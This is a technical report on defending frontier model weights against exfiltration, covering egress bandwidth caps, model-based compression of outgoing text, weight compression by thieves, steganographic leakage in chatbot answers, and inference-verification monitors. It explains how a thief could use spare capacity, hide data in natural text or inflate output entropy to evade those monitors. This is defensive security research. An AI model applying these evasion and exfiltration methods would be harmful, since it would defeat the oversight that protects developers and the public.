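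The assumption is more plausible for SL5 than for a public chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models do AI research internally, on a network with no outside connections, so the people who read the output are the company's own staff. If 5,000 employees each received 100,000 tokens a day, about as much as a short book, the total would be 1 gigabyte a day. At that rate, a thief would need more than four years to copy Kimi K3. But AI agents working outside the enclave could read much more than people do, so the real total might be far higher.

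The assumption fails completely when the secret is small. Some organisations adapt an open-weight model with a LoRA, a small file of adjustments to the weights, and only this file is secret. Rinberg calculates that an attacker could send out a 100-megabyte LoRA in 2.4 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabyte a day.

### How low can the cap go?

If a model has customers, the developer cannot set the cap below the amount of data they need to receive. If the weights take up M bytes and the customers need L bytes a day, the lowest workable cap is L bytes a day. A thief who uses all of that allowance needs M / L days to copy out the weights.

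Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 terabyte. On these figures, the cap would delay a theft by one day. Both numbers are rough, and Rinberg made a mistake in calculating the first. He starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At 2 bytes each, these tokens come to 2 terabytes, but Rinberg writes 500 gigabytes. He then assumes that half of the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter.

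Half is probably too high, as Rinberg himself suspects. A commenter on the post estimated the share of output at about 10 percent from OpenRouter's numbers. With both corrections, the estimate for OpenAI is 0.8 terabytes a day, so the two errors nearly cancel out.

The same reader thought that most leading models were larger than 1 terabyte, and gave a range of 1 to 10 terabytes. Kimi K3 is near the bottom of that range. Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.5 to 3 terabytes, depending on the number format. He has put Grok 5 at 6 trillion parameters.

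A large developer also runs its models in several data centres. If each one has its own cap, a thief inside one of them can use only that site's share of the traffic. With ten equal sites, Rinberg's figure of one day becomes ten days. But this helps only while the thief is confined to one site. Every site holds a full copy of the weights, so a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in a day. The developer therefore needs to stop a thief from moving between sites, and should add up the traffic from all of them when looking for a theft.

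Traffic has grown quickly as well. Google processed roughly 1 quadrillion tokens (a million billion) in July 2025. If 10 percent of them were output, Google sent out an estimated 7 terabytes or so a day. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the total had risen to more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, which gives about 21 terabytes a day on the same assumptions.

More recent figures cover only the model APIs, the connections through which other software uses Google's models. *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that these APIs processed about 19 billion tokens a minute in May and nearly 32 billion in late October. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives a figure of about 22 billion for July. If the rest of Google's traffic grew at the same rate, its total output in October was about 36 terabytes a day.

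The table shows how long a thief at one site would need to copy out the weights if the cap equalled that site's normal text output. The number of sites is an assumption, since the companies' figures are not public.

| Text leaving one site | Terabytes a day | 1-terabyte model | 10-terabyte model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, everything through one site | 1 | 1 day | 10 days |
| OpenAI, ten sites | 0.1 | 10 days | 100 days |
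| Google in July 2025, ten sites | 0.7 | 1.4 days | 14 days |
| Google in May 2026, ten sites | 2.1 | 11 hours | 4.7 days |
| Google in October 2026, ten sites | 3.6 | 7 hours | 2.8 days |

The Google rows probably overstate the problem. They include every model that Google runs, and text from a small model does not need to pass through the enclave that holds the best one. O'Shei argues that much of the API traffic comes from Google's own products, such as Search, where a single user action can use many tokens in intermediate steps. On the other hand, the figure of 2 bytes per token is right only if the site sends each token as a code number. Ordinary English text takes about twice as much space.

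The trend is bad for the defender. Google's monthly token count grew almost sevenfold in the year to May 2026, while the download size of Moonshot AI's largest model grew only by a factor of 1.6 between July 2025 and July 2026. If both trends applied to one company with a fixed number of sites, its cap would delay theft for only about a quarter as long as it did a year earlier.

This growth also weakens Greenblatt's original argument about lifetime output. He imagined a GPT-6 that would write 800 trillion tokens in its lifetime. If 10 percent of Google's tokens are output, its models write that many every two and a half months. He also assumed that GPT-6 would take up 100 terabytes, at least ten times as much as the reader's estimates for leading models in 2026. A lifetime limit smaller than the weights now looks unrealistic for a popular public model, unless the developer can compress its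 output enormously. Such a limit may still be possible for a model that only the company's staff use.

### Images and video

Images take up far more space than text. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, came out in August 2025 and had made more than 50 billion images by May 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply*. That is an average of about 190 million images a day. At about 1.5 megabytes per image, the size that Brown and colleagues assume, they come to some 280 terabytes a day, 13 times the estimate for all of Google's text in May. If ten sites shared this load equally, each site's cap would have to allow about 28 terabytes a day, which would let a thief copy a 1-terabyte model in less than an hour.

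Video needs even more outgoing data. Brown and colleagues' figures imply that a million people who each watch half an hour of generated video a day would together receive about 1,150 terabytes each day.

A developer can avoid most of this problem by generating media on separate machines, as Brown and colleagues suggest. The text model sends these machines a short description or a compact code, and they turn it into an image, so the low cap applies only to the text model's output. The connection to the media machines has to be slow too, or a thief could send the text model's weights to them and then out through their much larger connection. The image model's weights are protected only by the higher cap, so this arrangement suits a company that considers them less dangerous than the text model's.

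### Reducing what has to leave

The cap can only go as low as the amount of data customers need to receive, which is less than everything the model writes. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning usually doesn't have to be sent. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, sending only the answer cuts the outgoing text by 90 percent. Some systems also generate several answers and choose the best, and the rejected ones don't have to be sent either. Greenblatt recommends storing all the unsent text in case someone needs to inspect it later.

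A company's own researchers can use up a lot of the cap, because they run models on a very large scale. Greenblatt would give them computers in an intermediate zone next to the data centre. One limit would apply to data leaving the inner zone, which holds the weights, and another to data leaving the researchers' zone for the outside world. Much research data would never need to leave the site.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend placing systems that need a lot of data inside the weight enclave, and summarising results before they leave it. They also suggest that the most capable model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside to carry out. Compressing the remaining text before it leaves would allow an even lower cap.

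### Would a thief really use the whole cap?

All these estimates assume the thief takes over the entire connection. A reader of Rinberg's post objected that somebody would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The reader thought the important factors were how much spare capacity the developer leaves for busy periods and how long the thief can get away with an obvious attack.

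Rinberg agreed that a thief was unlikely to replace all of the traffic. He defended the calculation as a worst case that holds whatever the thief does, and said it was easy to adjust. For example, a thief who could use only 10 percent of the connection would need ten times as long. He also accepted that a real cap would need spare capacity, but expected the result to stay within the same order of magnitude.

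This reply gives too little attention to spare capacity, which a thief can use without disrupting customers. If the site with a budget of 900 gigabytes a day normally sends its customers 600, a thief who uses the whole budget can copy Kimi K3 in less than two days, but cuts off every customer. Using only the spare 300 gigabytes avoids this and takes 5.2 days, though the developer could still see from the counters that the site was using its full budget every day. Reducing the spare capacity to 60 gigabytes lowers the total budget by only 27 percent, but a thief who uses only that capacity then needs 26 days.

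If the thief does shut down the service, a delay of one or two days may be enough. Customers start to complain within minutes, so the developer is alerted near the start of the transfer and has until it ends to cut the connection. If the developer takes six hours to do this, at most 252 gigabytes can leave the site in the example, about 16 percent of Kimi K3. Compression leaves much less time. If the thief has first reduced the weights to half a bit per parameter, the extreme case that Brown and colleagues consider, the whole file is about 175 gigabytes and can leave in just under four hours.

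A theft that takes weeks gives the developer time to rearrange the weights. A neural network produces the same answers if its neurons (the small units that make up each layer) swap places, as long as their connections move with them. Greenblatt suggests shuffling the neurons at regular intervals, so that pieces copied before and after a shuffle do not fit together. The thief would have to restore a consistent order after each shuffle without attracting attention, or send out much more data.

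## Can ordinary traffic be compressed to allow a lower cap?

Compression can shrink a chatbot's text to about a tenth of its size without changing a word. A developer can then set the cap about ten times lower and still serve the same customers. If compression reduces the text to a fraction f of its size, the earlier delay of M / L days (the size of the weights divided by the customers' daily text) becomes:

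T = M / (L × f)

Each time compression halves the size of the text, the cap can also be halved, which doubles the time needed to steal the weights. Rinberg estimates a delay of one day for a 1-terabyte model and 1 terabyte of text a day. If the text is compressed to a tenth of its size, the delay becomes ten days.

Text compresses well because it is predictable. Most readers can guess the word that follows "The capital of France is", and a compressed file needs little space for a word that the recipient could have guessed. In 1951 Claude Shannon used this idea to estimate how much information English contains. *LLMZip* (2023) repeats the estimate using predictions from a language model, LLaMA-7B, and reports about 0.7 bits per character, compared with the 8 that a text file normally uses.

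Weights have no grammar or subject matter to help a program predict the next number, so a thief who wants an exact copy can compress them much less than text. A thief who accepts some damage to the model can compress them further, which reduces the defender's gain.

### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding is the standard way to use good predictions to compress data. The sender and receiver run the same language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token with probability p takes about −log2(p) bits to encode, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10.

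Suppose the reply is "Paris is lovely." and the model gives its four tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits | Range after this token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 to 0.5 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 to 0.4 |
| lovely | 0.05 | 4.32 | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.28 to 0.298 |

The sender starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. "Paris" gets the lower half. The sender then divides that half among the possible second tokens, and repeats the process for each later token. Likely tokens barely narrow the range, while the unlikely word "lovely" cuts it to a twentieth of its width.

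The final range is 0.018 wide, and the sender needs only enough binary digits to identify it. The six digits 010010 are enough, because every binary fraction that starts with them lies between 0.28125 and 0.296875. The receiver's model divides the range the same way, so the receiver can find which token's share contains the number at each step and recover the reply exactly. At 2 bytes per token, the uncompressed reply would take 64 bits, so the compressed fraction is 6/64, or about 0.09.

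### An inner and an outer data centre

The receiver needs a copy of the model that makes the predictions, so that model can't be the one the developer is trying to protect. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt proposes using a weaker model that the developer can risk having stolen, such as an open-weight model or one of its own older models. The inner data centre holds both models, and the outer data centre holds only the weaker one.

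A customer's question arrives at the outer site, which gives it a number and passes it inside. The strong model writes the answer, and the inner site compresses it using the weak model's predictions. Only the compressed answer and the question's number go back out over the capped connection, since the outer site already has the question. The outer site decompresses the answer and sends it to the customer.

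Chatbots usually pick at random among several likely tokens, and encoding those choices takes space. Greenblatt suggests that the outer site send in a random seed, a number from which both sites can generate the same random choices, though he is unsure of the exact scheme. He also notes that customers want to see an answer as it appears, but a separate message for every token would waste space on addressing. The inner site could instead send about ten tokens at a time for a batch of, say, 128 questions.

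The cap holds even if the compression software malfunctions, because the limiter counts bytes after compression. An intruder who tampers with the compressor can disrupt the service but cannot send more data than the cap allows.

The developer can improve the compression by training the weak model to imitate the strong one, and by training the strong one to avoid tokens the weak one is unlikely to predict, unless there is good reason to use them. Greenblatt hoped that this might reduce the compressed size to 0.1 bits per token, which would turn one day of delay into 160, but thought that figure unlikely without further measures. In a small experiment for the essay, Fabien Roger trained a small model to imitate a larger one and got below 1 bit per token, which would turn one day into more than 16. The test was fairly easy because the larger model always chose its most likely token.

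### How far does chatbot text shrink?

The most detailed measurements of compression for this purpose come from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, by Rinberg and colleagues. They sorted LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, into 50 topics. For each of ten topics, including coding, business and role-play, they trained an adapter (a LoRA) that adjusts the shared model, Mistral-7B, to that kind of text. They measured the compressed size of conversations not used in training, counting an uncompressed token as about 15 bits.

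Mistral-7B alone gave a compressed fraction of 0.18, and adding the adapter for the right topic halved this to 0.09. In practice the system has to choose the adapter itself. A simple program given only the customer's prompt chose the right one 55 percent of the time, but the fraction was still 0.10, partly because the wrong adapters averaged 0.13. On a second collection of chats, WildChat, the right adapter reduced the fraction from 0.17 to 0.10, while ordinary compression programs gave fractions between 0.36 and 0.49.

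Adapters helped less with Wikipedia articles, where the fraction fell only from 0.176 to 0.148. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that chatbot text is about twice as compressible as Wikipedia, but they compare chats compressed with adapters to Wikipedia articles compressed without them. Without adapters, the two are almost equally compressible. Chatbot text seems to compress better with adapters because they can learn its patterns.

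The adapters would lengthen the delay about tenfold. The site in the earlier example could cut its budget from 900 gigabytes a day to 90, and a thief would then need 17 days to copy Kimi K3 instead of 42 hours. For a company with Google's traffic, ten sites and a 1-terabyte model, the delay would grow from seven hours to less than three days. Compression gives a one-time gain, while traffic keeps growing. If the delay falls to a quarter of its length each year, as the trends in traffic and model size suggested, a tenfold saving offsets about 20 months of that decline.

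The cap also needs room for changes in what customers ask. Role-play compressed to 0.05 of its original size and general chat to 0.11, so a shift in topics could double the compressed traffic. Random passwords and encrypted files hardly compress.

Other media compress less than text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that a language model trained mainly on text could compress images to 43.4 percent of their raw size and speech to 16.4 percent. This beat the standard lossless formats, but it would shrink an image service's traffic by only a factor of about two. Generating the images on separate machines saves far more.

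### Making both sites agree

Arithmetic coding works only if both sites calculate exactly the same probabilities. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the 16-bit format that many models use, (2048 + 1) − 2048 comes out as 0, while 2048 + (1 − 2048) comes out as 1. Different chips add in different orders. A tiny difference can make the receiver decode the wrong token, and every later prediction is then based on the wrong text.

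Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, tested model-driven compression across two MacBooks with different chips. They compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 extracts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one laptop and tried to decompress them on the other. With ordinary arithmetic coding, none of the files decompressed successfully.

Their solution, PMATIC, rounds the probabilities so that small differences disappear. An extra "helper bit" tells the receiver which way to round when a probability is close to the boundary between two rounded values. With a large enough tolerance, every file came out correctly, but on a standard Wikipedia test that tolerance made the compressed text 3.2 times larger. A similar increase on chatbot traffic would reduce ten days of delay to about three. The increase may be smaller on text the model itself wrote,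 since Rinberg and colleagues used PMATIC on such transcripts and compressed them to about 1.6 times the theoretical minimum.

A developer that owns both data centres can instead use the same chips and software in both. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, rewrote the model's basic operations so that they always add numbers in the same order. On Nvidia H100 chips, they recovered all 20 test files and a longer 10-megabyte file exactly, with no loss of compression. This looks like the better choice for an inner and an outer data centre. If the inner site adds a checksum, any remaining failures are easy to catch, and it can send the text again.

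### What compression costs

Compressing every answer with a second model takes computing power. Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026) found in *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* that much of this computation was avoidable. In one common setup, arithmetic coding took 97 percent of the time and running the model took the rest. The program was processing the probability of every possible token, although the sender needs only the range for the token that actually comes next. Fixing this made compression 19 times faster, and their best result was 181 kilobytes a second on one Nvidia A100.

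Decompression is slower than compression, because the receiver has to recover each token before it can predict the next. With a model of half a billion parameters on one H100, Yan and colleagues compressed 81 kilobytes of Wikipedia text a second and decompressed 43 kilobytes a second. A terabyte a day at 2 bytes per token corresponds to about 2 terabytes of plain English. At these speeds, a developer would need roughly 290 H100s to compress that much text and 540 to decompress it. This would probably add little to the hardware that generates the text, since the shared model is much smaller than the one it helps to protect. Customers would not have to wait long either. Yan and colleagues decompressed 256 streams at once, each at about 40 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

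This half-billion-parameter model needed about 3.5 bits per token, or 0.22 of the uncompressed size, which gives less than five days of delay. Larger models compress text further because they predict it better, but they need more computing power. *Information Capacity* (2025) measures this trade-off across many open models. Rinberg and colleagues used Mistral-7B, which has 14 times as many parameters, so their tenfold reduction would need considerably more chips than the counts given here.

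### Shorter answers

Customers often don't need the model's original wording. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 solve 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then rewrite each solution as succinctly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the answer. They compressed both versions with Mistral-7B. The original solutions shrank to 7.3% of their size, and the rewritten ones to 3.9% of the original solutions' size. Writing ten short versions and keeping the most compressible one reduced this to 3.4%. The saving was larger on simple programming tasks.

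Rewriting text to be shorter reduces its compressed size by less than its length, because it removes predictable phrases that take very little data to send. In a typical example with the smaller Claude Haiku, the text became 3.6 times shorter, but its compressed size only halved.

A fraction of 0.034 to 0.039 means 26 to 29 days of delay. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives a more cautious 20 days, double the 10 days from lossless compression. Both figures assume that all traffic resembles competition mathematics. Rinberg and colleagues also tested only whether the model could work out the right answer from its own shortened solution, not whether people found the short versions clear. A student who wants an explanation may be worse off with a short version, and a customer who ordered a long document can't use a summary.

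### Ten yes-or-no questions

The most extreme method in the paper resembles the game Twenty Questions and sends only ten bits per problem. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tries to solve the problem and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether it has applied a tax to the right items. The large model, Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution.

Only the ten one-bit answers have to leave the inner data centre, because the inner site can run its own copy of Haiku on the same prompt to work out what the questions will be. A full answer from Opus averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens, depending on the test, so sending ten bits instead gives a compressed fraction of 0.0006 to 0.0037.

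| Method | Text tested | Compressed fraction | Days of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No compression | – | 1 | 1 |
| Shared model | Chats | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| Shared model, adapter chosen from the prompt | Chats | 0.10 | 10 |
| Shared model, correct adapter | Chats | 0.09 | 11 |
| Concise rewriting | Competition mathematics | 0.034–0.039 | 26–29 |
| Ten questions, if they always worked | Mathematics, science and code | 0.0006–0.0037 | 270–1,700 |

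But the questions often don't work. Rinberg and colleagues tested them on problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus got right. After the ten answers, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of these problems on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. The 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems.

Haiku might also have improved just by checking its work. To measure this, Rinberg and colleagues repeated the procedure with Haiku answering its own questions. In a third version, Opus both wrote and answered the questions.

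| Test | Problems | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers Haiku's questions | Opus asks and answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 110 | 19% | 23% | 28% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 29% | 28% | 31% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28% | 37% | 37% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 67% | 72% | 64% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 15 | 40% | 40% | 31% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 11% | 7% | 10% |
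| MBPP (simple programs) | 44 | 36% | 38% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 7% | 8% | 13% |

Across all 557 problems, Haiku fixed about 19 percent by answering its own questions and about 21 percent when Opus answered them. Most of the benefit therefore came from self-checking, which needs no data from the inner site. Opus helped more clearly on programs and expert questions when it wrote the questions as well as the answers, but those questions would then have to cross the capped connection too.

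Even the two-point advantage is uncertain, because the paper is inconsistent about whether Opus could see the correct answers during these runs. In a separate set of runs, Opus definitely had to rely on its own solutions, and a judge could end the questioning early. Averaged over the eight tests, Haiku solved 22.0 percent of the problems with Opus's help and 21.9 percent without it. These averages include problems that Opus could not solve either.

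Yes-or-no questions can be inefficient on competition problems. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten bits are enough to send it. Using the same ten bits for yes-or-no questions turned a wrong answer into a right one on only 7 percent of the problems.

Haiku's questions seem to be the main weakness. Sometimes it checked each step of a solution that started from the wrong idea, and Opus confirmed every step. On programming tasks it often asked about side issues, such as whether the program should reject negative numbers, and missed the actual bug. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. A better small model might ask better questions, but some gaps are hard to close with a few yes-or-no answers, such as when the small model can't calculate the square root of 17 to six decimal places.

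Failures can also be invisible to the customer, who receives a fluent answer from Haiku and can't tell that Opus would have given a different one. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calls this unacceptable in most sensitive settings and says the method is not ready for production. The procedure can also make correct answers wrong. Haiku failed 11 percent of the geometry problems it had previously solved, although some of this may be because its answers ordinarily vary between attempts.

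In principle, the inner site could simulate Haiku's final answer, notice when it is wrong, and send the full compressed answer instead. The judges in these experiments were not reliable enough for that. Even with a perfect judge, full answers would make up most of the traffic even if few exchanges failed. Suppose a successful exchange has a compressed fraction of 0.001 and a full answer has one of 0.09. If one exchange in ten fails, the delay falls from 1,000 days to about 100, and if half fail, it falls to 22. About four in five exchanges now fail on problems that really need the large model. At that rate the delay would be 14 days, only slightly more than adapters give alone.

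### Keeping intermediate work inside

Holding back reasoning and rejected drafts multiplies the savings from compression. If sending only the answers cuts the text by 90 percent, as in the earlier example, compressing those answers tenfold turns one day of delay into 100. The actual gain depends on how much of a company's output is already hidden, which outsiders don't know.

Holding text back is harder with AI agents, which work through many steps and often need to return to earlier reasoning. Greenblatt proposes storing that reasoning inside under a reference number, so that a later request can point to it without the text going out, though this makes the system more complicated. Material that an agent reads is less of a problem, because incoming data does not count towards the cap. In a rough survey of about 20 colleagues who use AI models and coding agents, Rinberg found that they received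 about 5 gigabytes a week and sent in about 20 times as much.

Greenblatt also suggests opening the researchers' zone next to the inner data centre to outside customers, with a subsidy for heavy users whose results don't need to leave. But each additional customer gives a thief another possible way in.

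## Can a thief stay within the cap without being noticed?

A cap limits how many bytes leave the data centre, but not what those bytes contain. A thief who stays under it can still weaken the delay as a defence by shrinking the weights, so that fewer bytes have to leave, and by hiding them in normal-looking answers, which makes the theft harder to notice and gives the thief more time. In the earlier formulas, shrinking lowers the compressed fraction c, and hiding lowers the daily chance of detection p.

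### How far can weights shrink?

Developers already compress models to run them faster and on cheaper hardware. A thief can compress them further, because the stolen copy does not have to work straight away. Brown and colleagues therefore trained each compressed model a little more before testing it, which repaired some of the damage from compression. They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25.

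| Model | Bits per parameter | Compressed fraction | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 0.13 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 0.07 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 0.04 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 0.19 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 0.14 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 0.09 | 48.5 |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The exam score also does not capture all of the damage. On ordinary web text, the original model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones, compared with 40 for the compressed model.

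Compression hurt the 7B model more, perhaps partly because it got only 50 million tokens of repair training instead of 1 billion. At 1.5 bits per parameter it scored below the uncompressed 1.5B model, so a thief would have done better to download the smaller model for free.

Brown and colleagues also mention compression of 100-fold and more, including 160-fold for Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta. They extrapolated these figures from how far the compressed weights differ from the originals, and did not run full tests on the compressed Llama models. A small average difference does not guarantee a working model. The difference tended to shrink as models got larger, which suggests that large models compress better, but the exam scores in the table suggest the opposite.

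Kimi K3 is already in a 4-bit format, so at 1.15 bits per parameter it would shrink only about fourfold, to 400 gigabytes. If the site's budget were 90 gigabytes a day, the theft would take four and a half days instead of 17. These experiments don't show whether a model of that size would still work well after this compression.

A developer can try to make the weights harder to compress. Compression exploits patterns, so Brown and colleagues gave a small model extra training that penalised similarities between the rows of numbers in each layer. This made the weights 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Even a 10 percent improvement would only extend a 100-day delay to 110 days, which does little against a thief who can shrink the file by a factor of four or more.

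### Filters that look for strange text

Weights sent as raw numbers, or as words standing in for numbers, would look nothing like a chatbot's answers. Simple pattern-matching catches the crudest attempts. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Adam Karvonen, 2024) proposes a better filter, which uses a small language model to measure how surprising each outgoing text is, known as its perplexity.

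Karvonen's proposal contains no experiment, but its arithmetic shows why the filter does not have to be perfect. If a developer let 100 megabytes of flagged text through every day, a thief who used all of it would need 20,000 days to move 2 terabytes. The filter also works well with the compression scheme that uses an inner and an outer data centre, because text to which the small model assigns a low probability compresses badly and uses up more of the cap.

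A thief can hide data in text that reads naturally. Brown and colleagues assume that this hidden leakage can carry about 5 bits per English word. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 result which suggests that better filters cannot solve the problem. If ordinary cryptography works, a thief can in principle hide messages in a way that any given practical filter will miss.

But the hidden message cannot contain more information than there is randomness in the honest text. A chatbot's random choice of tokens leaves plenty of room for a message. If the defender knew exactly which token the model should have picked each time, the thief could not hide anything.

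### How inference verification works

Inference verification gets close to this by using a random seed, which makes the model's choices repeatable. A defender who knows the prompt, the model and the seed can work out what the answer should have been. In the scheme that Rinberg and colleagues propose, this takes five steps:

1. A gateway outside the inference server records every prompt and answer, with the seed and the version of the model.
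2. A trusted verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. For each record, it runs the model once over the prompt and the answer together. This gives the probability of every possible token at every position.
4. It uses the seed to find which token the model should have picked at each position, and scores the token in the answer by how easily an honest server could have produced it.
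5. If too many tokens score badly, the security team investigates.

The verification server takes the recorded answer as given and checks each token separately. If it wrote its own answer from scratch, a single different token would change everything after it.

The scoring has to allow for small rounding differences between computers. Suppose "Paris" has the range from 0 to 0.5 and "Rome" has the range from 0.5 to 0.7, and the server picks whichever token's range contains its random number. If the number is 0.3, the answer must be "Paris", because no rounding error could move the boundary that far. If the number is 0.49999, a tiny error could make an honest server pick "Rome", so the verifier has to accept both. (The experiments used a different way of picking tokens, which adds a random amount to each token's score and takes the highest, but the principle is the same.)

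A thief who wants to pass the check can only use the positions where the verifier accepts more than one token. If it accepts a_t tokens at position t, the most that an answer can leak is:

log2(a_1) + log2(a_2) + … bits

A position leaks nothing if only one token is acceptable there, and at most 1 bit if two are. This limit holds for any method of hiding data, so the defender does not have to guess which method the thief will use.

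About 0.1 percent of honest tokens from a 30-billion-parameter model got the worst possible score, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second test based on how highly the model ranked the token before any randomness was applied. A token with a bad score counts as "suspicious" if it is near the top of the ranking and "dangerous" if it is not. If the cut-off is set at about the top eight tokens, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits, while a token chosen freely from the whole vocabulary could carry about 17.

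### How much can still leak?

Rinberg and colleagues tested the scheme on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief would have to use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity to avoid detection. That makes the theft more than 200 times slower, which is the basis for the earlier estimate of 200 days.

The paper states the false-positive rate inconsistently, as 10^-2 (1 percent) in the abstract and as 10^-2 percent (0.01 percent) in the list of contributions. The second is probably right, since the plots show the rate in percent. In an honest answer of 500 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5 percent at the lower rate and 99 percent at the higher one.

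The factor of 200 compares the thief with someone who could fill every token with stolen data, which even a crude filter would detect. Verification slows a thief who already has to write natural text by a factor of only about 40, since five bits per word is roughly 3.6 bits per token, and 0.5 percent of a token's capacity is about 0.09 bits. In Brown and colleagues' scenario with 200,000 accounts, that would still turn 188 days into about 20 years.

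The 200-day figure is much shorter because it assumes that the thief can collect all of the service's answers, not just those sent to 200,000 accounts. The tenfold gain from compressing ordinary text does not lengthen it, because compression lowers the number of bytes per token, while a thief hiding from the verifier is limited by the number of tokens. With both compression and verification, a thief who doesn't care about detection needs ten days, and one who does still needs about 200. The gain from holding back the model's reasoning does multiply with the gain from verification, because fewer tokens leave.

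*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 workshop paper by Petrie and Mühlhäuser, applies the same principle to agreements about how AI developers may use their computers. Under their proposal, an outside verifier would check that permitted work explains the data leaving a site. The better the verifier can predict that data, the less room there is to send out the results of undeclared work.

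### Honest servers vary too

The limit on leakage depends on how much the outputs of honest servers differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to the verification scheme, reports that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when a trusted server re-ran them. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three alternatives. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that varying only the number of requests a server handles at once changed between 0.36 and 0.59 percent of tokens in a model with a billion parameters.

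Answers from commercial services may vary more than those from laboratory set-ups. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, and the answers differed at about 5 percent of positions. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, the figure was 0.2 percent.

Checking with the same chips and software used for serving reduces the disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues found that small faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B were hard to distinguish from honest variation when they pooled results from different hardware, but easy to detect when the hardware matched. On fixed hardware, special software can remove most of the variation, which would let the verifier require every token to match. However, large services often mix several kinds of chips and software.

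Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that the slowdown fell to between 60 and 118 times when the attacker could choose prompts that made the model's output less predictable. On ordinary prompts, the slowdown for a 30-billion-parameter model was 146 times, which was already below the original claim. Kezins recommends adjusting the threshold at each position to match the model's uncertainty there.

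### From odd tokens to an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues left developers to decide how many odd tokens should set off an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the obvious rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token, on four models and found it useless. Within 250 answers, it raised a false alarm on at least 98 percent of honest streams. It also missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed, because those attacks used tokens the model ranked highly.

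This result fits the earlier false-positive rate. For the larger models, 250 answers contain around 100,000 tokens, so a rate of 0.01 percent gives about ten false alarms.

Their replacement collects evidence across many answers, and works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. The monitor starts with a stake of 1. After each answer, the stake grows if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding does not easily explain, and otherwise shrinks or stays the same. The monitor learns from trusted traffic how often such mismatches occur honestly, and sets the odds so that it cannot expect to profit from an honest server. A theorem from 1939 then gives the chance that the stake ever reaches a level K:

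P(stake ever reaches K) ≤ 1 / K

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set K at 200, which gives a 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm. They allow another 0.5 percent for errors in measuring the honest rate. The total of 1 percent covers the whole monitoring period, however long it lasts. This figure holds only if conditions stay the same, so the developer has to measure the honest rate again after changing the software or if customers start making different kinds of requests.

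The new rule caught the thief without the seed in every test, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. The test streams reused the same 250 answers for each model, so they provide little evidence about rare events in a real service.

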